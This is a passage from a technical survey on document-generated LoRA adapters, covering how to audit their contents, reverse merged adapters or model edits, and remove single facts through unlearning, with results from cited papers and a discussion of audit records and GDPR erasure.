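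An adapter's contents seem to be a bigger obstacle to auditing than the way it was made. DIT worked across ranks, and the introspection adapters worked on models trained by quite different methods. Swadha and colleagues' writers also coped with adapters made by another method, but failed when the adapters contained behaviour instead of text. DIT similarly failed when hidden topics were replaced with headlines.

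Some differences could still cause trouble. Goel and colleagues trained D on adapters that change every linear layer, while Doc-to-LoRA changes one matrix per layer. *Code2LoRA* (2026), which turns a collection of code into an adapter, is less restricted and changes all seven types of matrix. Most of a SHINE adapter is also the same for every document, so an existing introspection adapter might make the model describe this shared part, for instance a habit of giving short answers, and leave out the document.

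The type of content is a greater concern, because a behaviour such as mentioning tidal pools affects many answers, whereas a delivery date in a contract affects very few. Even the news test required a one-sentence summary of 100 stories about the same event. A similar summary of a contract might be "a supply agreement for pallets", which would help an auditor who knows nothing about the adapter but wouldn't show that someone had altered the date.

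A fair test would train D on adapters from one generator and evaluate it on new documents, with questions about single facts as well as the general subject. The training data would be easy to produce, because the generator can turn any collection of known documents into labelled adapters. The test should include pairs of documents that differ in one detail, and unedited models to measure how often D reports a change when there is none.

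Until then, an auditor can use these reports as leads. If a report mentions pallets, the auditor can ask the model about pallets with and without the adapter and compare the probabilities of the answers. This should expose many invented reports, but it can't find a change that no report mentions.

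## Can an injected adapter be undone?

Undoing an adapter means recovering the base weights W, or at least a model that behaves like the original. How hard this is depends mainly on which files the operator kept.

### Detaching an adapter

If the adapter is attached, the operator loads the model without it. This restores the base model exactly, because W never changed. Transformers, a widely used software library, has functions to load, switch and delete adapters, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*.

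Removing an adapter can leave traces of the document in a conversation that is already under way. The model's earlier answers are still in the prompt, and the key-value cache still holds intermediate results from the adapted model. If the document was a contract, its delivery date could therefore turn up in a later answer. Starting a new conversation prevents this.

### Subtracting a merged adapter

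The safest way to undo a merged adapter is to replace the merged model with a saved copy of the base model. For a public model, the operator can download the same version again and compare checksums to confirm that the files match.

An operator who has no copy of the base model but kept the adapter can subtract it from the merged weights. For Doc-to-LoRA, this means computing W = W′ − αBA, which requires each layer's scaling factor α as well as B and A. Storing these for Gemma 2 at 16 bits per number takes about 5 MB, compared with around 5 GB for the base model.

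Subtracting the adapter would always recover W if arithmetic were exact, but computers round. Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Its values are 0.0078125 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.00390625 apart between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a weight is 1.0 and the adapter adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, is closer to 1.0 than to 1.0078125, so the merged file contains 1.0. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.99609375. The restored weight is off by about 0.0039, which is more than the 0.003 the adapter was meant to add.

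Subtracting the adapter restores most weights exactly. Between one power of two and the next, bfloat16 values are evenly spaced. If a weight and its merged value lie in the same interval, merging causes an error of at most half a step. Subtraction then gives a number within half a step of the original weight, which almost always rounds back to it. This can fail when the weight is a power of two, like the 1.0 in the example, or when the adapter moves it into an interval with wider steps. The relative error is largest for weights that are small compared with the adapter's change. If a weight is 0.001 and the adapter adds 0.1, the steps near the merged value are 0.0005 wide, and the error can reach a quarter of the original weight.

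Errors like these probably change few answers, because the developers already accepted similar ones when they chose bfloat16. But the result isn't identical to the original file. Storing the merged model in a 32-bit format makes the rounding steps 65,536 times finer and avoids nearly all of the error, though it doubles the size of the file.

A merge is harder to undo if the model is quantised. Quantisation saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits, and a 4-bit format has only 16 levels. If an operator merges an adapter, quantises the result in steps of 0.01 and keeps only that file, each weight can be off by up to 0.005, which is more than the 0.003 the adapter added in the example above. Subtracting the adapter leaves these errors in place, and quantising the result again may add more. Blocks of weights also usually share a scale that depends on the largest weight in the block, so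 changing one weight can shift the stored values of its neighbours. It is therefore better to keep the adapter separate from a quantised model than to merge it.

### Generating the adapter again

Someone who has lost the adapter but still has the document could run the generator again and subtract the result. This is an inference from how generators work, not an experimental finding. They would need exactly the same text, the same version of the generator, and the same settings for rank, scale and chunk length. Adding a sentence to the first page of a contract, for example, could move the boundaries of all later chunks and change their adapters.

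Even the same settings may not give identical weights. Doc-to-LoRA can process all layers at once or one at a time. Charakorn and colleagues describe these two modes as mathematically equivalent but note that results can differ slightly, because the modes use different low-level routines and floating-point results depend on the order of operations. An operator should therefore record the mode too, although the differences are probably too small to matter much for subtraction.

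A greater difficulty is that the generator normally needs the base model to read the document, and an operator who has the base model can just reload that model. Regenerating the adapter is mainly useful when the operator has since added other adapters to the merged model and wants to keep them.

With Doc-to-LoRA, the operator might also be able to undo a merge without the base model. The first layer's adapter depends only on the vectors that enter that layer, and merging doesn't change these. The operator could generate that adapter, subtract it, and run the restored layer on the document. From the output, the generator could produce the second layer's adapter, and the operator could continue through all 26 layers. Rounding errors would build up, but no step requires weights that the operator lacks. This wouldn't work with SHINE, because its first layer's adapter also depends on activations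 from later layers.

Other merged models can also help recover a lost base. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) reconstructed the weights of Mistral 7B almost exactly from 8 to 12 models, each made by merging a different ordinary LoRA adapter into that base.

### Further training after the merge

Subtraction no longer restores the earlier model if someone has continued to train the merged one. If F is the change from this later training, the weights are

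W″ = W + BA + F

and subtracting BA leaves W + F. This is neither the base model nor a model that anyone has trained or tested.

F also depends on the adapter, because training started from the merged weights. Suppose a weight was 2.0, the adapter raised it to 3.0, and later training lowered it to 2.5. F is then −0.5, and subtracting the adapter's 1.0 gives 1.5. If the same training had started from the base model, the weight might also have ended near 2.5, with F at +0.5. Subtracting the adapter doesn't remove the part of F that corrected for it.

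Later training can also teach the model the injected facts a second time. If the training data includes replies from the merged model containing the fact that the supplier must deliver 40 pallets, F may store it too, in which case subtracting the adapter won't remove it.

To get the original model back, the operator then needs a saved copy of W. To keep the benefits of the later training without the contract, the operator would have to repeat that training from W, leaving out any examples that contain the contract's facts. If the later training only fitted a second adapter and the operator kept it, subtracting both adapters restores W, apart from rounding.

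### Tracing an edit from the weights alone

In the hardest case, the operator has only the edited weights, without the base model, the adapter or the document. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for edits to single facts, such as changing the model's completion of "The chancellor of Germany is" from "Olaf Scholz" to "Friedrich Merz". Most of the experiments use ROME and its variant r-ROME, which add a rank-1 matrix to one MLP matrix in a middle layer.

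They first try to find out what the new answer is. Their method, EditScope, trains part of the model to read the edited matrix:

1. They make many edits with known answers and save the edited matrix from each.
2. They add five new tokens with random vectors to the model's vocabulary. These five tokens are always the input, in place of a question.
3. At each training step, they insert one of the saved matrices into the model and train the other weights in one layer so that the model outputs the answer belonging to that matrix.
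4. They then insert a matrix that wasn't in the training data and see which answer the model gives.

Training used 600 matrices from edits to 20 kinds of fact, such as someone's native language or employer. On new edits of the same kinds, the method correctly recovered the answer ROME had inserted in 99% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for Qwen2.5 7B. On 11 other kinds of fact, accuracy ranged from 87% to almost 100%. Youssef and colleagues attribute this success mainly to overfitting by ROME, which makes the new answer far too probable.

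The result depends on the editing method. EditScope also found more than 99% of the answers with MEND, 91% with MEMIT on Qwen2.5, and 66% with MEMIT on Mistral 7B. With AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to directions that should not affect other knowledge, it found less than 3%.

EditScope recovers the answer "Friedrich Merz" but not the question it answers. A separate classifier predicts the kind of fact from the edited matrix. With 30 kinds to choose from, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama 3, where guessing would give about 4%. The training edits seem to start from the original model, so training EditScope seems to require that model. An auditor who has never had it would need to make the training edits on the already edited model, which is a different test.

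### Reversing an edit without knowing it

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues use no training and no information about the fact. They apply singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 components in order of strength:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The strengths σ are called singular values. If the edit is much stronger than anything else in the matrix, it should make up most of the first component or the first few. Deleting the k strongest components should then remove it.

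Deleting the strongest component of an edited matrix removes a low-rank edit only if the edit stands out from the rest of the matrix. Suppose W is a 3 × 3 matrix with 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its three components multiply the first number of an input by 3, the second by 2 and the third by 1. Adding a rank-1 edit of 9 in the third position changes the diagonal to 3, 2, 10, so the strongest component is now the one with the edit. Deleting it leaves 3, 2, 0, which removes the edit but also the original 1. If the edit were only 0.5, the diagonal would be 3, 2, 1.5, and deleting the strongest component would remove the original 3 and leave the edit in place.

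How clearly ROME's edits stand out varies by model. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component was almost the same as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 for the first component and 0.45 for the second. In Llama 3, no component averaged more than 0.37, so the edit was spread over several of them.

The table gives the best result for each method and model. An original answer counts as restored if the model's next token is the same as before the edit. For methods that change several matrices, the number of deleted components is per matrix.

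| Method | Matrices changed | Model | Components deleted | Original answer restored | Edited answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| ROME | 1 | GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| ROME | 1 | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| ROME | 1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| MEND | 6 | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 6 | GPT-J | 1 | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| MEMIT | 5 | Mistral 7B | 54 | 74.8% | 1.8% |
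| MEMIT | 5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 54.9% | 6.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 5 | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% | – |
| AlphaEdit | 5 | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64% | – |

Removing the edit is easier than restoring the original answer. For example, GPT-2 XL originally placed a road called National Highway 45 in Georgia, and an edit moved it to Venezuela. After the reversal, the model placed it in Mexico. Some other failures are harmless, such as "footballer" instead of "soccer player".

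The best number of components to delete is also hard to choose without the original model. With MEND on GPT-J, deleting one component from each matrix restored 71% of the answers, but deleting two restored only 11%. Youssef and colleagues could pick the best number because they knew the original answers, which an operator with only the edited model wouldn't know. The figures in the table are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what that operator should expect.

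Reversing ROME edits seems to have small side effects. On the edited questions, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions fell from 10.1 to 0.6 for Llama 3 and from 11.6 to 0.2 for GPT-J, but only from 9.0 to 1.5 for Qwen2.5. Llama 3 also did about as well on six general language tests after the reversal as before it, though this compares it with the edited model rather than the original. These test results are weak evidence about reversing AlphaEdit's changes to Llama 3, because that reversal deleted more than half of the 4,096 components in each of five matrices, while the ROME reversal deleted only 15 components from one matrix.

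Reversal also becomes harder when a model has many edits. When MEMIT edited 1,000 facts at once, the best results were 67% for Mistral 7B and 47% for Qwen2.5, compared with 75% and 55% for single edits, while AlphaEdit's results hardly changed.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tested the same kind of reversal on models with 100 edits, using rephrased questions. On one of their two datasets, after ROME's edits were reversed, Llama 3's answers matched the original model's for 79% of the edited facts, compared with 61% for MEMIT and 51% for AlphaEdit. Before the reversal, 21 to 28% already matched, because the edits didn't always carry over to the new wording. Jiang and colleagues think MEMIT and AlphaEdit are harder to reverse because they spread their changes over several layers. Deleting the strongest components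 removes useful edits along with harmful ones, so their own method tries to reverse only selected facts.

### What this means for generated adapters

MEND's results are the best reason to think this method could work on generated adapters, because MEND also uses a trained network to compute a low-rank change. Its edits were almost entirely in the strongest component of each matrix. A generated adapter for a single-fact document might behave similarly, though this is an inference. Adapters for longer documents differ in ways that should make reversal harder.

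Generated adapters have a higher rank and change more of the model. For a document of four chunks, Doc-to-LoRA's adapter has rank 32 and changes each of Gemma 2's 26 down-projections. An operator would have to delete at least 32 components from each one, or 832 in total, even in the ideal case where the adapter makes up exactly the strongest components. SHINE changes 252 matrices in Qwen3-8B. Every deletion can also remove something that the base model needs.

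The adapter may also be too weak to stand out from the base weights, since Doc-to-LoRA often fails to override facts that the base model has learned well. If a generated adapter is closer to the edit of 0.5 in the small example than to the edit of 9, deleting the strongest components would damage the base model and leave the document's information in place. Anyone with an adapter and its base model could check this in a few minutes by comparing the singular values of αBA with those of W.

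An operator with several SHINE adapters could subtract their average from the merged model. Because the adapters are so similar, this would probably bring the weights much closer to W but leave much of the contract's content in place. For a closely related generator, Swadha and colleagues' method extracts keywords from what remains after such a subtraction.

EditScope is also a poor fit, since it outputs one answer per edit and a contract contains hundreds of facts. Success would need a different measure, because the base model had no correct answer about the contract to restore. After a successful reversal, the model should answer both questions about the delivery date and unrelated questions as the base model does. A researcher could test this by merging adapters for documents of different lengths, deleting between one and a few hundred components from each changed matrix, and comparing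 the model's answers to both kinds of question with the base model's.

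## Can a single fact be removed, and does removal count as unlearning?

Suppose the contract encoded in an adapter gives the name and phone number of a contact person at the supplier, and she asks the company to delete both. Detaching the adapter would remove her details, but also the delivery terms, which the company still needs. The company has to remove only her details, and she may want evidence that they are gone.

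### What counts as unlearning

The usual definition compares the model with one that never had the data. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget (the forget set) and D∖F the rest. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can lead to slightly different models. In *exact unlearning*, every possible model is as likely to come out of the procedure as out of training from scratch on D∖F. *Approximate unlearning* tolerates a small difference. In a common version, for every set S of possible models,

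P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Both tests need a retrained model as the reference, but many papers on "unlearning" leave it out and count a method as successful if the model stops giving the right answer. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, object that a model can pass this test by refusing to answer, while a retrained model might still give a partly correct answer. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deletion measured against retraining, and to use other names for refusal, suppression and fact editing. Rephrased questions or a little further fine-tuning often bring suppressed material back.

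A model retrained without the contract may also still know the contact person's number if a second contract lists it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, therefore separate two goals. "Untraining" removes the effect of the given examples, as in the definition above. "Unlearning", in their sense, removes everything the examples represent, so the result should match a model trained without any document that mentions her. Her request is probably for unlearning, but most formal guarantees cover only untraining.

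Retraining also has a weakness as a standard, because perfectly deleting one person's data can expose other people's. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions and observing the results.

For a generated adapter, the reference comes from running the generator on the document without the woman's details. This is equivalent to retraining because a run of the generator put the document into the weights. It takes a fraction of a second, and with fixed settings the result is the same each time, apart from small rounding differences. No one seems to have applied the definition to document generators, but it applies easily as long as only the adapter holds the fact.

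### Where else the fact may be

The base model may have learned her number from the supplier's website. The company can check by prompting the base model for it with no adapter attached. If the model gives the number, another adapter can suppress that answer. *BLADE* (2026) trains LoRA adapters for this purpose, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts a trainable matrix after the MLP of selected layers. The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and is then trained to suppress the unwanted knowledge. Switching off either kind of adapter restores the original model, which *BLADE* lists as a practical benefit. For the woman it is a drawback, because the base weights still contain her number and anyone with the files can recover it.

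With train-time injection, the generator itself may store the fact. Dhankhar and colleagues start their generator from random weights, so any facts stored in it come from its training. Each training question comes with several randomly chosen facts, so a fact also appears in examples that don't ask about it. To remove a fact exactly, the developers would have to delete it from every example that contains it and retrain the generator.

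Generators for test-time injection could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Doc-to-LoRA's generator was trained on millions of web pages, and the supplier's page might be among them. Nobody seems to know how much a generator retains of a single training document. A tester could generate an adapter from an unrelated text and check whether that adapter makes the model more likely to give the woman's number.

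Finally, the adapted model may have repeated the number in emails, logs and summaries, and someone may have trained another model on these. An adapter can also become part of a later one. *vSFT*, which adapts a model while it works on tasks, merges adapters from individual tasks into a lasting one. Deleting the text behind one of the original adapters does not change the merged one. Detaching the contract's adapter therefore clears only one of the four places where the number may be.

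### Editing the text

The simplest way to remove a fact from an adapter is to delete the fact from the document and generate a new adapter. *vSFT* describes this as a general advantage of generators, since people can store and edit adapters as text and turn them into weights only when needed.

In outline, its own system has a language model attempt a task, such as putting a clean tomato in a microwave in a simulated household. After each failure, a supervisor model writes advice, which goes into a queue of limited length. The generator then reads the instructions, some examples and the queue, and outputs an adapter for the next attempt. This adapter replaces the previous one, so advice that has dropped out of the queue no longer contributes directly. But the supervisor reads the queue when it writes new advice, so a later entry may repeat an earlier one. The company can have the same problem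 if a summary of the contract includes the phone number and is also used as input for an adapter. The experiments measure success at tasks, and no one has used the system to test forgetting.

The company also has to decide what to put in place of the number. Cutting the sentence out would shift the boundaries of later chunks, while a placeholder of the same token length would preserve them. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes the same choice for ordinary training, where one can leave a deleted example's slot empty or close the gap. In all four tests on a model with 160 million weights, the two options led to different weights. Both leave out the deleted data, so an auditor needs to know which one the company chose before comparing adapters.

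A new adapter can also change other answers. Each of Doc-to-LoRA's queries takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a chunk, so removing a few tokens slightly alters every row of A and column of B for that chunk. Before replacing the old adapter, the company should check that the new one still gives the right delivery terms.

### Dropping a chunk

For a long document, the company doesn't have to regenerate the whole adapter, because Doc-to-LoRA, by Charakorn and colleagues, builds it as a sum with one term per chunk of text. Each term has its own rows of A and columns of B.

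With four chunks of rank 8, the second chunk occupies rows 9 to 16 of A and columns 9 to 16 of B in every layer. Deleting these removes its term, leaves the others unchanged, and lowers the rank from 32 to 24. Because Doc-to-LoRA processes each chunk separately, the generator would have produced the same remaining terms if the second chunk had never existed, provided the other chunks keep their boundaries. This meets the definition of exact unlearning for the adapter, with the whole chunk as the forget set.

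Some training methods use the same idea. Abdullah X describes SISA, which splits the training data among separate models so that a deletion affects only one of them, and S3T, which assigns parts of the data to separate small components of a single model.

A chunk can hold up to 8,000 tokens, which is much more than a phone number. The company can instead edit the chunk, generate its adapter again and replace the old rows and columns with the new ones. Nothing smaller than a chunk has its own term. A chunk's update is a sum of eight rank-1 parts, but each part comes from an average over the whole chunk, so none belongs to a single fact.

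*MAAT* (2026) fits an adapter to a set of facts, keeps it separate from the base model, and then tries to remove some of those facts by training the adapter further. For a generated adapter, editing the source document and regenerating the adapter takes less work and gives a result that an auditor can reproduce.

Deleting a chunk removes only what that chunk contributed. If the contract names the woman on page 1 and again on page 40, deleting the chunk with one mention leaves her name in the other chunk's contribution. The company has to search the text for every mention, including indirect ones such as "the supplier's head of logistics", so it must have kept the text.

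The method also depends on the generator. SHINE-R concatenates its chunk adapters too, but the content of one chunk changes how it processes the next. An operator could delete the second chunk's term exactly, but the third and fourth terms might still carry traces of that chunk. Exact removal would require regenerating the adapters for every chunk after the edited one.

When several documents are combined into an adapter of fixed rank, one of them can't later be deleted by subtracting its update. For example, if one update has 3 and 0 on its diagonal and another has 0 and 2, their sum has 3 and 2 on the diagonal and rank 2. If the adapter is limited to rank 1, the closest approximation keeps the 3 and drops the 2. Subtracting the first update then leaves nothing, although the second document should remain. Subtracting the second leaves 3 and −2, which pushes the model away from a document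 the adapter no longer contained. Latent Merger mixes documents inside the generator before any weights exist, so there is no separate update to subtract. In both cases, to delete a document, the operator has to keep the original texts or adapters and combine them again without it.

### Generators that output a removal

A generator could also be trained to make a model forget. In *Learning to Forget using Hypernetworks*, Lara Rangel, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) present HyperForget, which they believe is the first use of hypernetworks for unlearning. Their target models are tiny classifiers of handwritten digits, with at most seven hidden units. They saved millions of versions of these classifiers during training, along with each version's loss on every digit, and trained a generator to output a classifier's complete weights for a requested set of losses. To forget the digit 2, one requests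 a high loss on 2 and a low loss on the others.

The generated classifiers never recognised the forgotten digits. Those from one version of the generator kept 91 to 94% accuracy on the other digits, compared with 92 to 95% for retrained classifiers. With a second version, accuracy fell to 74% when the task was to forget only the digit 2. The generated and retrained classifiers gave the same answer on 42 to 75% of images of the forgotten digits. Lara Rangel and colleagues consider low agreement on these images desirable, but under the retraining definition, agreement should be high.

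HyperForget also moves the knowledge into its generator instead of removing it. The generator learned from classifiers that could recognise a 2, and anyone who has the generator can request such a classifier again. Five of the ten digits had to serve as fixed points that the generator can never forget. Saving millions of versions of a large language model would be infeasible.

*UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) generates LoRA adapters for image generators such as Stable Diffusion from a 768-number vector representing the prompt. If the prompt asks for a cat and cats are on the list of forbidden concepts, the adapter steers the model towards something else, such as a forest. If the prompt asks for a dog, which is not on the list, the adapter is close to zero and the picture comes out as usual.

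Training the generator requires no example adapters. The generator also receives a step number s, and it is trained so that the difference between its outputs for steps s and s + 1 matches the step gradient descent would take to suppress the concept. It learns the whole course of a fine-tuning run for many concepts at once, whereas training separate adapters for 100 celebrities would take 100 runs. Wójcik and colleagues report that it balances suppressing concepts and preserving image quality better than earlier methods. But by the retraining definition this is suppression, because the image model's own weights don't change and the model draws cats again without the generator.

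No one seems to have published an equivalent for language models, where a generator reads a text and outputs an adapter that removes it. The closest relative is probably *Recover-to-Forget* (2025), which trains a network to estimate a full language model's gradient from low-rank updates, avoiding the backward pass through the full model. Like MEND, it works from gradients instead of a document.

One could also generate an ordinary adapter from a text and subtract it from a base model that already knows the text. This is untested and looks unpromising. SHINE's adapters, for example, are so similar that subtracting one would mostly remove what they have in common.

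### Auditing a removal

Where retraining is too expensive, auditors often use a membership test, which tries to distinguish the deleted records from records the model has never seen. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and many evaluations take it as a sign of forgetting. To check this interpretation, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. For the retrained models, the score on those 200 texts should have been about 0.5. It was close enough on one of the two text collections, but on the second it was 0.122 for one model and 0.257 for the other.

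The choice of comparison texts probably explains the score of 0.257. In that collection, the 200 texts came from books that were probably in the base model's original training data, while the comparison texts came from books that probably weren't. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison texts with unused texts from the first group, the score rose to 0.523. They tried this replacement for only one of the models.

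Their own audit sets three conditions. The membership score must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The loss on the deleted texts must move at least half as far as it does with retraining, while the loss on the other texts moves by no more than a fifth of that distance. Perplexity on the remaining texts and on new ones may rise by at most 10%. They tested three approximate methods in several settings on the collection where the membership test was valid, and none passed. Some badly damaged models would have passed on the membership test alone.

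Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, look inside the model instead. They run texts through the model before and after unlearning and record the activations in the last layer. For each of the two models, they train a simple classifier to tell from these activations whether a text belongs to the forget set. The two classifiers must also agree with each other, so they can use only information that was there before and is still there afterwards. The amount of this information is the *residual knowledge*:

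residual knowledge = H(Y) − ½ [ H(Y | before) + H(Y | after) ]

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether a text is in the forget set, which is at most 1 bit. The other two terms are the uncertainty that remains when the classifiers are given the activations. The table gives results for models that were taught about invented authors and then made to forget some of them. "Forget quality" is a standard score for how closely the model's answers match those of a retrained model.

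| Method | Forget quality, Llama | Residual knowledge, Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss on the forgotten texts, and gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on the rest. NPO and SimNPO train it to disprefer the forgotten answers. RMU disturbs the activations for the forgotten material. Retraining is an important control, and its near-zero values show that the classifiers weren't just recognising the subject of the texts. SimNPO and RMU have almost the same forget quality, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual knowledge.

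The "forgotten" material was also easier to recover from models with more residual knowledge. Residual knowledge had a correlation with successful recovery of 0.60 to 0.71 when the researchers fine-tuned the models slightly and 0.45 to 0.56 when they altered the activations. A standard membership test correlated less strongly with recovery, at 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44 respectively. The paper calls these numbers correlations in one place and regression coefficients in another, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

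The measure is a lower bound, since a better classifier might give a higher value. A high value is good evidence that the removal failed, but a low one is weaker evidence that it worked. RMU may score well partly because it scrambles the activations that the classifiers read, which isn't the same as matching a retrained model. The audit also needs both versions of the model and many texts from inside and outside the forget set, so it wouldn't work for checking the removal of a single phone number.

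No one seems to have used either audit on generated adapters. The audits would add little if the company has regenerated the adapter from an edited text, because that adapter is already the reference. They would be more useful if someone had merged the old adapter into a model and then trained that model further.

### Records that make deletion checkable

Even if a model perfectly matches one retrained without a record, the match can't prove that a company deleted anything. Thudi, Jia and colleagues show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so a company could claim to have unlearned a record without changing the model. They conclude that an auditor can check only whether the company ran a particular procedure, so the company has to keep records of it.

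Abdullah X shows what this requires in ordinary training. His system logs the examples, random seed and learning rate for every small batch and saves the model at intervals. After a deletion request, it returns to the last version saved before the model first used the deleted data, then repeats the rest of the training without that data. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separately run reference bit for bit. But the records must be kept from the start, and if the deleted examples are scattered through the training data, almost all of the training has to run again.

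A generated adapter needs a much shorter record, which follows from how generators work:

- the source text, with its chunk boundaries and the rows and columns that belong to each chunk
- the exact versions of the generator and base model, with the settings for rank, scale and processing mode
- a hash of the adapter file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file
- every model into which someone merged the adapter, and every dataset that contains the adapted model's answers
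- each deletion request, with the edit that followed

An auditor can then run the generator on the edited text and compare the result with the adapter in use. The list of merges and datasets shows where else to look, but it can't rule out unrecorded copies.

The records can leak what the company deleted. Once the new adapter is in place, the company should destroy the old text and the old adapter. Otherwise, someone could compare the two adapters, find what changed, and try to read the deleted details from the difference. Keeping a hash of the old contract is safer than keeping the contract, but someone with the edited version could try every possible phone number until the hash matched. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this.

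It is less clear whether all this would satisfy the law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, but Gulati and Wunder point out that it provides no method for testing a trained model for remaining influence. Abdullah X notes that whether any technical procedure is legally sufficient depends on the context.
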